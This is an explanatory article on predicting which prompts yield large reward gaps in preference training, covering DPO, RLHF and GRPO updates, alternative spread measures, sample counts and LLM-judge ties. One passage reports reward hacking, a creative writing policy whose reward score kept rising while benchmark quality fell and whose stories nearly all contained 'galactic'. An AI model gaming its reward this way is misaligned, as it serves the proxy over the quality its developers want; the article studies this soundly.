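# Predicting which prompts will produce large reward gaps between sampled responses, and whether training on them helps

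## Where reward gaps arise in preference training and why one would predict them

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The developer trains it further to give responses that people prefer. Usually, the developer samples several responses to a prompt from the model, scores them, and updates the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to track human preference.

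Preference training learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. If every response earns about the same score, there is little to learn from comparing them, and the computation that produced them may be largely wasted. The *reward gap* of a prompt is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among its sampled responses, and a *high-gap prompt* is one whose gap is large relative to the rest of the pool. The gap depends on the policy, the reward model and the number of samples. Since generating and scoring responses costs money, developers would like to know which prompts have large gaps before paying for the responses. A *gap predictor* is any procedure that estimates this. Whether high-gap prompts make better training data is a separate question, on which published results conflict.

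Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, illustrate the contrast with two prompts. Nearly every response to "Are you an AI assistant?" is some variation on yes, so the scores should be close together. Responses to "How to hack a computer?" can range from a proper refusal to harmful compliance, and a reward model that has learned from preferences about harm will presumably score those far apart. The second example depends on the policy, though, because a model that always refuses in much the same words would produce a small gap there too.

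### From one prompt to a DPO pair

The hacking request comes from a pool of prompts, and two pools appear very often in this literature. UltraFeedback contains about 60,000 varied prompts, each with responses and fine-grained ratings of those responses. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has over 160,000 human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the main experiments of Guo and colleagues, the policy is a small open model with seven or eight billion parameters. It writes five responses to each prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A reward model then scores them. Suppose the scores for the hacking request are 3.1, 2.8, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.9. The reward gap is the highest score minus the lowest, or 4.0. The top response, perhaps a refusal with an offer to explain computer security, becomes the *chosen* response, and the bottom one becomes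 the *rejected* response. The middle three go unused.

How much is a gap of 4.0? The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns scores into a probability of preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

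Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The larger the gap in score, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 4.0 corresponds to a 98% chance that a rater prefers the first response. A gap of 0.1, which the identity question might well produce, corresponds to a 52.5% chance.

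Developers fit the reward model with the same formula, minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over a set of labelled comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score for one prompt changes none of the preference probabilities. Comparisons within prompts can therefore determine the gap in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of one prompt's scores relative to another's.

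The pair now goes into training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) updates the policy on chosen and rejected responses without a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from an older objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from a *reference model*. The reference model is an anchor, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training, and the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy under that objective has a known form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. When one puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, the prompt-only term appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels.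 What remains is a loss in the policy and the reference model only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $h(y)$ measures how much more probable the policy $\pi$ makes a response than the reference model does. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The difference inside the brackets is the *implicit reward gap*.

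The reward model's score determines which response is labeled chosen and which rejected, but it does not appear in this formula. At the first training step the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for both the hacking pair and the identity pair. So if a large reward gap helps DPO, it must help indirectly, for instance because the label is more likely to be right or because the two responses differ more in substance.

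A developer then wants to know whether training improved the policy. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, compares the policy's responses with reference responses. Its *length-controlled win rate* is the policy's share of wins, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard makes similar comparisons on harder prompts, against responses from an early version of GPT-4. Guo and colleagues give standard errors of one to two percentage points for their results on both benchmarks, about the size of many of the differences they report between selection methods.

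### The branch that uses the scores directly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs no pairs at this stage. The policy trains on all the sampled responses, and the reward model's scores go straight into the update. The long-standing algorithm for this, proximal policy optimization, requires an additional network of about the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does away with that network and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. Each response $i$ gets an *advantage*:

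$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A response's advantage is how much better it did than the others for the same prompt, in units of the group's spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

With the five invented scores from above, the refusal gets an advantage of about 1.3 and the worst response about −1.2. Dividing all five scores by 40 would shrink the gap from 4.0 to 0.1 but leave the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation they are divided by shrinks by the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a side effect of this division for questions with right and wrong answers. When nearly all responses are correct, or nearly all incorrect, the standard deviation is low and the advantage is higher.

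*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) omits the division and only subtracts the group mean. The refusal's advantage is then 2.06 with the original scores and 0.05 with the shrunken ones. The advice to "train on high-gap prompts" therefore means something different under each version of the formula, and readers need to know which version an experiment used before they interpret its result.

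Rewards can also come from automatic checks, such as comparing a response with a known answer in mathematics. Baldo and colleagues describe these *verifiable rewards* as the current standard, with preference models still valuable for open-ended work like counselling and fiction. A verifiable reward is usually 0 or 1, so the gap between a prompt's responses is also 0 or 1. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, and the compute used to sample the responses is wasted. This case is much simpler than that of a reward model with a continuous score, and results from one may not carry over to the other.

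A gap in a preference model's scores may also not reflect a gap in quality. When Baldo and colleagues trained a creative writing policy on the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising while its result on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". Two stories may therefore have a large reward gap because only one contains that word, even if it is no better than the other.

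### When a prompt can drop out, and what that saves

Baldo and colleagues draw 16 responses for each of 32 prompts at every step, or 102,400 responses over 200 steps. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. A developer can discard an unpromising prompt at several stages, but discarding it later saves less computation.

| When the developer drops the prompt | Already spent on it | Saved |
|---|---|---|
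| Before any generation | The prediction | Generation, scoring, labelling, training |
| After pilot samples | A few responses and their scores | The remaining responses and scores, labelling, training |
| After scoring all responses | All generation and scoring | Labelling, training |
| After labelling | Everything except training | Training |

"Labelling" here means a separate, usually expensive judgment by human annotators or a strong judge model. If the reward model itself picks the chosen and rejected responses, scoring and labelling are one step, and the last two rows of the table merge.

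*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting prompts before generating responses can save more computation than selecting them after scoring. The experiments used online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and the reference model is a copy that the developer updates from time to time. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using every prompt took 19.8 EFLOPs (one EFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Less-is-More, an earlier method that generates and scores responses for all prompts and then trains on the best 30%, took 11.3 EFLOPs, about 43% less than using every prompt. The paper's own method, which uses clusters of similar prompts to choose 30% of the pool before generating responses, took 5.97 EFLOPs, a saving of about 70%.

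The method ranks prompts by the policy's own log-probabilities, not by the reward gap, but the compute totals would be much the same for a gap predictor that takes similar compute to run. Training on a random 30% of the prompts takes 5.82 EFLOPs, which also saves 70% of the training compute. A predictor is therefore worth using only if the prompts it keeps are better for training than a random selection.

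The Less-is-More figures also give a rough split of compute between generation and training. The method avoided 8.5 EFLOPs by not training on 70% of the data, so training on everything must have taken around 12, and generating and scoring responses something like 7 or 8, assuming the selection step itself took little compute. Generation was therefore the smaller part here. It tends to be the larger part in reinforcement learning with large groups of responses per prompt, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accounts for most of the training compute. How much a developer could gain from prediction therefore depends heavily on the number of responses per prompt.

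Kim and colleagues use *pilot samples*, a few responses generated first for each prompt, to decide which prompts to drop. In one of their configurations, each training step needs 128 prompts with 64 responses each. Plain GRPO takes 128 prompts without filtering and generates 8,192 responses. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, starts with 384 prompts, generates all 64 responses for each (24,576 in total), and then removes prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. The pilot method also starts with 384 prompts but generates only 16 responses for each. It uses these to pick 128 prompts and generates another 48 responses for each of those, for a total of 12,288. It also trains on the pilot responses for the selected prompts.

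That is half as much as DAPO requires but still 50% more per step than training without selection, so the better prompts have to reduce the number of steps enough to make up the difference. In the best case, the pilot method matched GRPO's accuracy with 1.9 times fewer responses. With a starting budget of only 16 responses per prompt, however, it saved almost nothing in two of four settings. All of these tests used math problems with 0-or-1 rewards. Estimating the spread of a continuous score from a few samples seems harder than detecting that a model sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails.

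Selecting prompts after they have been labelled saves the least work. Guo and colleagues did this in an experiment whose stated aim was to reduce annotation. They ranked UltraFeedback prompts by preference variance, a measure related to the reward gap, and trained on the top 10% using the dataset's existing response pairs and labels. They describe these labels as human, but Zhang and colleagues attribute them to GPT-4. Because the labels already existed and ranking the prompts required generating five new responses for each, the experiment reduced training computation but added generation. A developer starting with unlabelled prompts could reduce annotation by ranking them first and sending only the top ones to annotators, but would still need to generate responses for the ranking.

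Much of the work on "prompt selection" does the same. Less-is-More, DAPO and the main experiments of Guo and colleagues all make their selections after responses have been sampled and scored, so they measure reward gaps and do not predict them. Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about filters in reinforcement learning, which improve the updates but do not reduce the compute spent on generation. These experiments can still test whether training on high-gap prompts helps, and they produce the records of prompts and gaps from which one could build a predictor. However, they do not show whether a method that uses less compute than full sampling would have found the same prompts.

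A gap measured with the initial policy is only a forecast of the gap for the policy a thousand training steps later, so relying on early measurements also involves prediction. Guo and colleagues account for this in their theory. Their bound linking a prompt's measured preference variance to its later DPO update includes an error term for how far the policy has moved since the measurement.

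## Choosing the quantity to predict: gap, variance, preference variance or mean reward

A gap predictor needs a target, a single number to forecast for each prompt. The reward gap is the obvious candidate, but there are several reasonable ways to summarize the scores of, say, five responses in one number. These summaries rank prompts differently, so a predictor can accurately forecast a quantity that is of little use for training.

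Suppose the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt $x$ and the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The reward gap is

$$G_n = \max_i r_i - \min_i r_i$$

The reward gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and the responses with those scores are the pair that DPO usually trains on. The gap doesn't depend on where the other scores fall between those two, and a single outlier can make it large.

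The *expected gap of two random responses* averages over all pairs instead:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| \;\approx\; \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |r_i - r_j|$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the policy. This is the relevant gap when a developer draws only two responses per prompt, as Razin, Wang and colleagues did in the reinforcement learning runs for *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

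*Reward variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from the prompt's mean. Razin and colleagues note that it is also an average over pairs:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

So $V$ measures the same differences as $D$ but squares them, which gives a few large differences more weight than many moderate ones.

*Preference variance* (PVar) first turns each difference into a probability of preference with the logistic function $\sigma$, and then takes the variance of those probabilities. Guo and colleagues estimate it as

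$$\widehat{\text{PVar}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The average probability is exactly 1/2, because the sum counts every pair in both orders and the two probabilities add up to 1.

*Mean reward*, $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$, does not measure spread. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, use it as an inverse measure of difficulty, reasoning that a prompt is hard for a policy if the policy's responses keep scoring low. It belongs in the comparison because developers have often already recorded it and may hope to use it in place of the gap.

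Reward variance and PVar both depend only on differences between rewards, as the pairwise formula for variance shows. They differ because PVar passes those differences through the logistic function, which compresses large ones. Guo and colleagues instead justify PVar by saying that DPO's loss depends on differences in reward, and that a prompt whose responses have high but very similar rewards could still have a high reward variance. The second claim is wrong, because similar rewards give a low variance however high they are.

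### Two prompts with the same gap

Suppose two invented prompts have five responses each. On the "one-hit" prompt, four responses score 0 and one scores 8. On the "ladder" prompt, the responses score 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| | One-hit (0, 0, 0, 0, 8) | Ladder (0, 2, 4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 8 | 8 |
| Expected gap of two random responses | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Reward variance | 10.24 | 8.0 |
| PVar | 0.10 | 0.20 |
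| Mean reward | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The one-hit scores have a mean of 1.6. Four of them are 1.6 below the mean and one is 6.4 above it, so the variance is (4 × 2.56 + 40.96) / 5 = 10.24. The ladder scores have a mean of 4 and a variance of (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 5 = 8. The standard unbiased estimate divides by 4 instead of 5, which gives 12.8 and 10, so the one-hit scores still have the larger variance.

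For PVar, consider the ten pairs of responses. Four of the one-hit pairs differ by 8. Since $\sigma(8)$ is 0.9997, each of them contributes 0.4997², or about 0.25. The other six pairs are ties, with a preference probability of 0.5, and contribute nothing. The average is therefore about 0.10. The ladder prompt has no ties:

| Difference | Pairs | $\sigma$ | Contribution per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
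| 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.232 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.248 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.250 |

These contributions add up to 2.02, and dividing by ten pairs gives 0.20.

Each pair contributes the squared distance of its preference probability from 1/2, so neither a pair's contribution nor PVar can exceed 0.25. A reward difference of 4 already brings a pair to 93% of that maximum. Beyond this point, PVar mostly reflects how many pairs the reward model separates clearly and hardly depends on how far apart they are. For five responses with evenly spaced rewards, increasing the spacing from 4 to 8 doubles the gap from 16 to 32 but raises PVar only from 0.243 to 0.250.

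Prompts whose responses fall into two groups can't get near the ceiling. Even with an even split between refusals and harmful compliance, only about half of all random pairs contain one of each, so PVar reaches at most about 0.125 (or 0.15 in a sample of five that splits three to two). This is awkward because Guo and colleagues introduce PVar with a hacking request of this kind, yet five essays of steadily increasing quality would get a higher PVar.

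The choice of quantity matters much less with verifiable rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is correct, then $M = p$, $V = p(1-p)$, $D = 2p(1-p)$, and PVar is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the mean reward determines the spread exactly. The gap is cruder because it is 1 whenever the sample contains both a right and a wrong answer, whether the policy succeeds 10% or 50% of the time.

### What mean reward adds

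For continuous scores, the mean doesn't determine the spread. Five responses can have similar scores whether they are all bad or all excellent. Mean reward is a separate property of the prompt, and how reliable it is depends on the data.

Xiao and colleagues computed the mean reward for the UltraFeedback prompts and concluded that ten samples per prompt give a stable ranking, because the distribution of means looked much the same with ten samples as with twenty. This is limited evidence, since individual prompts can swap places while the distribution stays the same. The statistical test they cite also gave a p-value below 0.05, which would normally count as evidence that the distributions differ. A comparison with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings for 800 of the prompts is more persuasive, as the ratings fell in the same quarter as the mean reward in more than 85% of cases.

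Another weakness of mean reward is that, unlike the measures of spread, it includes the per-prompt offset that pairwise training leaves undetermined. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether this offset is just noise. It pooled responses to many prompts, selected the 30% with the highest scores, and checked their human helpfulness ratings, which ranged from 0 to 4. It then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's mean score, estimated from twelve separate responses. The subtraction lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six of the paper's main reward models, so the raw means carry information about quality. On a second set of prompts, however, 34% to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores was between prompts, while human ratings hardly differed between prompts. A low mean may therefore reflect a hard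 prompt in one dataset and a quirk of the reward model in another.

### The number of samples

The reward gap grows with the number of responses, since each new response can widen the range and none can narrow it. If $F(s)$ is the probability that a response scores below $s$, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \int \big(1 - F(s)^n - (1 - F(s))^n\big)\, ds$$

For normally distributed scores, this comes to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation:

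| Responses | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 3.53 | 4.7 |

So the same prompt appears to have a gap about a third larger with ten responses than with five. A developer who pools runs with different sample counts and picks the prompts with the largest gaps will partly be picking those with the most samples.

Dividing by the multiples in the table corrects for this only if the scores are roughly normal. Suppose a policy gives a bad response one time in 20 and a good one otherwise. Five samples will contain a bad response 23% of the time and twenty samples 64% of the time, so the expected gap nearly triples, whereas for normal scores it would grow by about 60%. It is safer to reduce the larger samples to the size of the smaller ones. For example, with ten scores on record, one can average the gap over every subset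 of five.

The measures that average over distinct pairs do not drift in this way, and neither does the variance when computed with a divisor of $n-1$. But these estimates are noisy. With five normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value, and with ten it is 47%. A predictor trained on such estimates will look worse than it is, because part of its target is random noise.

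### Scale, temperature and the choice of reward model

Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ multiplies the gap by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$. This doesn't change how one reward model's gaps or variances rank the prompts, but it can change how PVar ranks them. Dividing all the scores in the worked example by 8 gives the one-hit prompt a PVar of 0.021 and the ladder prompt 0.018, which reverses their order. When the differences between scores are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so PVar is roughly one-eighth of the variance and ranks prompts the same way. The ceiling has an effect only when the differences are large.

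PVar therefore makes sense only if the scores are in the right units. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, although the model may be over- or underconfident. Score differences from a model trained on ratings, or from a judge that marks out of 100, don't correspond to probabilities in this way. For those scores, a developer can fit a divisor $\tau$ on labelled pairs so that $\sigma((r_i - r_j)/\tau)$ matches how often people preferred the higher-scoring response.

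For gaps and variances, normalization matters when a developer compares or combines several reward models. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then normalized each model's scores by subtracting the mean of all 5,000 and dividing by their standard deviation. That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, which don't affect gaps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that such differences account for 45% to 65% of the score variance across eighteen reward models and judges on one dataset, so two models that separate responses equally well can have different normalized variances. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues divided by the square root of the average within-prompt variance instead, which seems better for ranking prompts. Standardizing each prompt's scores separately, as GRPO does, would give every prompt a variance of 1, so variance could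 no longer distinguish prompts.

A single constant cannot correct for a reward model that stretches the scores on some prompts and compresses them on others. Razin and colleagues built an extreme case by multiplying their ground-truth reward model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The order of responses within each prompt stayed the same, so the model was still perfectly accurate by the usual measure. But the gaps on those prompts nearly vanished, and a developer who ranked prompts by gap would have discarded nearly all of those prompts. In a less extreme case, five reward models that differed only in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses gave average variances between 0.31 and 0.63 for the same policy, after normalization.

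Xiao and colleagues report that when prompts are ranked by mean reward, the rank correlation is 0.72 between two reward models and 0.68 between two policies. The hardest quarters under the two reward models had about 60% of their prompts in common. Rankings by gap may well carry over less reliably from one model to another, since the gap depends only on the highest and lowest scores for each prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, which happens when the second policy almost never writes the responses that the reward model would score differently.

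Sampling temperature sets how strongly the policy favours its most likely words, and it affects some prompts more than others. Suppose the first word of a response determines whether the policy refuses a request or complies, and that it complies 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces this to about 4% and cuts the variance by more than half. A prompt with an even split between refusing and complying would not change. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.7, Xiao and colleagues at 0.8 and Razin and colleagues at 1, so their figures are not directly comparable. A developer should measure the target at the temperature that the training run will use.

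### Gaps from a judge

Some developers use a language model as judge instead of a reward model. A judge that scores each response separately tends to reuse a few scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference labels were equal for only 16%. A gap of zero from such a judge is therefore poor evidence that two responses are equally good. Even a large gap can be misleading, because the top score nearly always went to more than one response, so the chosen response is a random pick among those tied.

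Ties also affect PVar. If a judge's marks out of 100 go into the logistic function unscaled, a difference of 5 points already gives a preference probability of 99%, so PVar is roughly a quarter of the share of pairs that are not tied.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reduces ties by averaging the judge's possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely mark as usual. On a nine-point scale, the most likely marks were equal for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with a small Llama model. On those tied pairs, the averages picked the better response about 70% of the time. A finer scale alone did not reliably reduce ties. Going to 99 points lowered the Llama model's tie rate to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%. If a judge's probabilities are not available, a developer can average repeated marks. Modrzejewski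 and Radzikowski averaged ten marks per response from each of two Claude models and still had ties in 27% and 36% of within-prompt pairs.

The other way to reduce ties is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. On 7,000 pairs, this lowered the tie rate in Landesberg's study from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among the pairs that had equal marks but different reference labels, the direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often tell apart responses that its marks were too coarse to separate. Pairwise verdicts do not give a reward gap, but they provide what PVar needs if the judge can state them as probabilities. The drawback is that they take more calls. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten calls, or twenty if the judge sees both orders, while marking the responses separately takes five.

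Each pair needs to be judged in both orders because judges have a *position bias*: they tend to favour whichever response comes first (or second). Suppose a judge prefers the first of two equally good responses with a probability of 0.7. If each pair appears in only one order, a prompt whose responses are all equally good gets a PVar of (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, about a sixth of the maximum. Averaging over both orders, as Wang and colleagues do, brings it back to zero. *J1* (2025) trained both pairwise judges and judges that score each response separately. Even the best pairwise judge gave inconsistent verdicts in up to 20% of cases when the order changed, whereas the judge that scored responses separately had ties in as few as 9%.

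Position also affects marks when responses are marked separately. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges using a rubric favour marks at particular places in the list of options, and that the order of the criteria also shifts the marks. Some of this bias should cancel in the gap if every response to a prompt is marked with the same rubric in the same order, but it will add to the gap if the order changes at random between responses. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders removes much of the error for most models. For measuring gaps, it seems sensible to use the same few orders for every response.

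### Matching the target to its use

Which quantity to predict depends on what the developer wants from the selected prompts. If the aim is to get labels that are likely to be right when a reward model or judge picks the chosen and rejected responses, the natural target is the gap between those two responses, at the number of samples the training run will use. Gaps above 4 add little, because the Bradley-Terry probability is already 98% at that point. A developer could cap the target there, or just predict whether the gap will exceed some threshold. Landesberg's pairwise results support the general idea, as the judge's accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in the reference labels to 94.1% on pairs with a large one.

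That gap was in the reference labels, whereas a gap in the reward model's own scores includes the model's errors. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then the highest- and lowest-scoring responses differ in true quality by, on average, only half the observed gap. Drawing more samples increases the true difference and the observed gap in the same proportion, so error still accounts for half the gap. If all the responses were equally good, five samples would still produce a gap that averages 2.33 standard deviations of the error.

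A developer may instead want prompts that change the policy a lot. Reinforcement learning uses every sampled response, so a measure that covers all of them makes more sense than one based on the two extremes. Reward variance is the usual choice because Razin and colleagues link it to how fast the policy can improve. PVar has a similar role in Guo and colleagues' theory for DPO. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of what the variance measures.

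The choice is hardest when deciding which human labels to buy. If the labels will be used to train the policy, prompts with large true differences between responses are attractive because annotators tend to agree on them. If the labels are for improving the reward model, the same prompts may be a waste of money. By the reward model's estimate, the label on a pair with a gap of 4 carries only about 0.13 bits of information, compared with a full bit for a pair at even odds. But annotators make the most mistakes on pairs at even odds, and a confident reward model can be wrong, so the size of the gap alone is not a sufficient reason to pay for a label.

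Developers can also ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, when scores are normally distributed, such responses differ more in score on average than two responses to the same prompt, which makes the annotations more reliable. These comparisons would also help determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, making mean reward more trustworthy. However, they do not directly compare responses to the same prompt, as DPO and GRPO do in training.

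## What a reward gap does to the training update

Developers look for prompts whose responses get widely spread scores because they expect these prompts to change the policy more. Whether that happens depends on how the update uses the scores, which differs between plain RLHF, GRPO and DPO.

### Why equal rewards teach an RLHF policy nothing

RLHF improves the policy in small steps along a *gradient*, the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. The longer the gradient, the bigger the step. For one prompt, the expected reward is $V = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, and its gradient is

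$$\nabla V = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Suppose every response earns the same reward $c$. Then $c$ moves outside the sum, and what remains is the gradient of $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)$. Probabilities always add up to 1, so that gradient is zero. It makes no difference whether $c$ is an excellent score or a terrible one. For the same reason, one can subtract the mean reward without changing anything:

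$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, (r(x,y) - V)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Only the distance of each score from the prompt's own mean matters.

In a simplified version of the earlier hacking example, the policy has a single adjustable parameter $\theta$. It refuses with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise complies, and a refusal scores $g$ points more than compliance. The gradient of the expected reward is then $p(1-p)g$. For the same 4-point gap, the gradient is 1.0 when the policy refuses half the time and about 0.04 when it refuses 99% of the time.

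RLHF also penalizes drift from the reference model. Razin and colleagues fold this penalty into the reward, so each response's reward becomes $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the first step the logarithm is zero, so the reward is unchanged. Later, a prompt whose responses all have the same $r(x,y)$ can still produce a gradient, which comes entirely from the penalty and pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

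### How the spread limits the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended the argument from zero spread to small spread. They proved that

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the rewards over the policy's responses to the prompt, $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs can react to a small change in its parameters. Since the variance is the square of SD, the right-hand side grows with the cube root of the reward variance.

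The proof assumes that rewards lie in a fixed interval, here from −1 to 1, and that the policy generates one token at a time, using softmax to turn raw outputs into probabilities. The bound applies to the exact expected gradient for one prompt, which developers can't compute for a language model and instead estimate from a few samples. Its constants are too loose to predict the size of any actual gradient, since the multiplier is $3{,}000\gamma$ for responses of up to 500 tokens. The bound is useful because it shows how the ceiling on the gradient scales with reward variance, falling by a factor of 10 when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000.

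A shorter argument gives a tighter upper bound. In the formula with the mean subtracted, $\nabla \log \pi$ has length at most $2L\gamma$, and the average distance of a reward from the mean is at most SD. The gradient is therefore at most $2L\gamma \cdot \mathrm{SD}$, which is below the published bound for any rewards between −1 and 1. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 lowers this new bound by a factor of about 32. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related bound, in which the squared gradient is at most the reward variance times the average squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$. The paper uses verifiable rewards and calls the variance *learnability*.

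Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales updates to a roughly standard size, but this doesn't make up for the small gradients of low-spread prompts. Razin and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a low-spread prompt still contributes very little compared with the others. They also proved that the bound extends to proximal policy optimization, with an extra term for how far the policy has moved since it last generated responses.

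A small gradient at the start doesn't rule out fast progress later, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. Two years later, Razin and colleagues closed this loophole by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the variance is low. For the expected reward to rise by a given amount, training needs at least a time proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

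The same limit applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward it stands in for. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The constant depends on how sensitive the network remains to its parameters during training.

This result is more about reward models than about prompts, because the variance is an average over the whole training set. If half of the prompts have no variance, dropping them doubles the average but lowers the minimum training time by only about 21%. The theorem therefore implies little benefit from filtering prompts, even if the minimum were a good guide to the actual time.

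### What is left of the gap in GRPO

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of a gap from the update. This is why dividing all five scores by 40 earlier left the advantages unchanged. In the example of refusing or complying, this division changes the gradient from $p(1-p)g$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which no longer depends on $g$. Foster and colleagues likewise note that their bound no longer depends on the variance when they apply it to GRPO.

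The balance between good and bad responses still matters. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) adds up the absolute values of the advantages in a group of $G$ responses with rewards of +1 and −1. The total is $G\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards before normalization. In a group of eight with four successes, every advantage has a size of 1, so the total is 8. With a single success, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, for a total of about 5.3. This uneven split therefore lowers the upper limit on the update by about a third. The result in *LILO* is compatible with this because it uses the squares of the advantages, which add up to $G$ for any split.

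So for GRPO it makes sense to predict whether a prompt will have any real spread and how evenly its responses will divide, but not how large the gap will be. GRPO also amplifies noise when the gap is tiny. Suppose five responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as in the creative writing experiments of Baldo and colleagues, this prompt barely affects the policy. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the errors as large as the advantages on a prompt with real differences. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but this helps only when the scores are almost identical.) Removing low-gap prompts saves computation in both cases, and in GRPO it also removes noise from the update.

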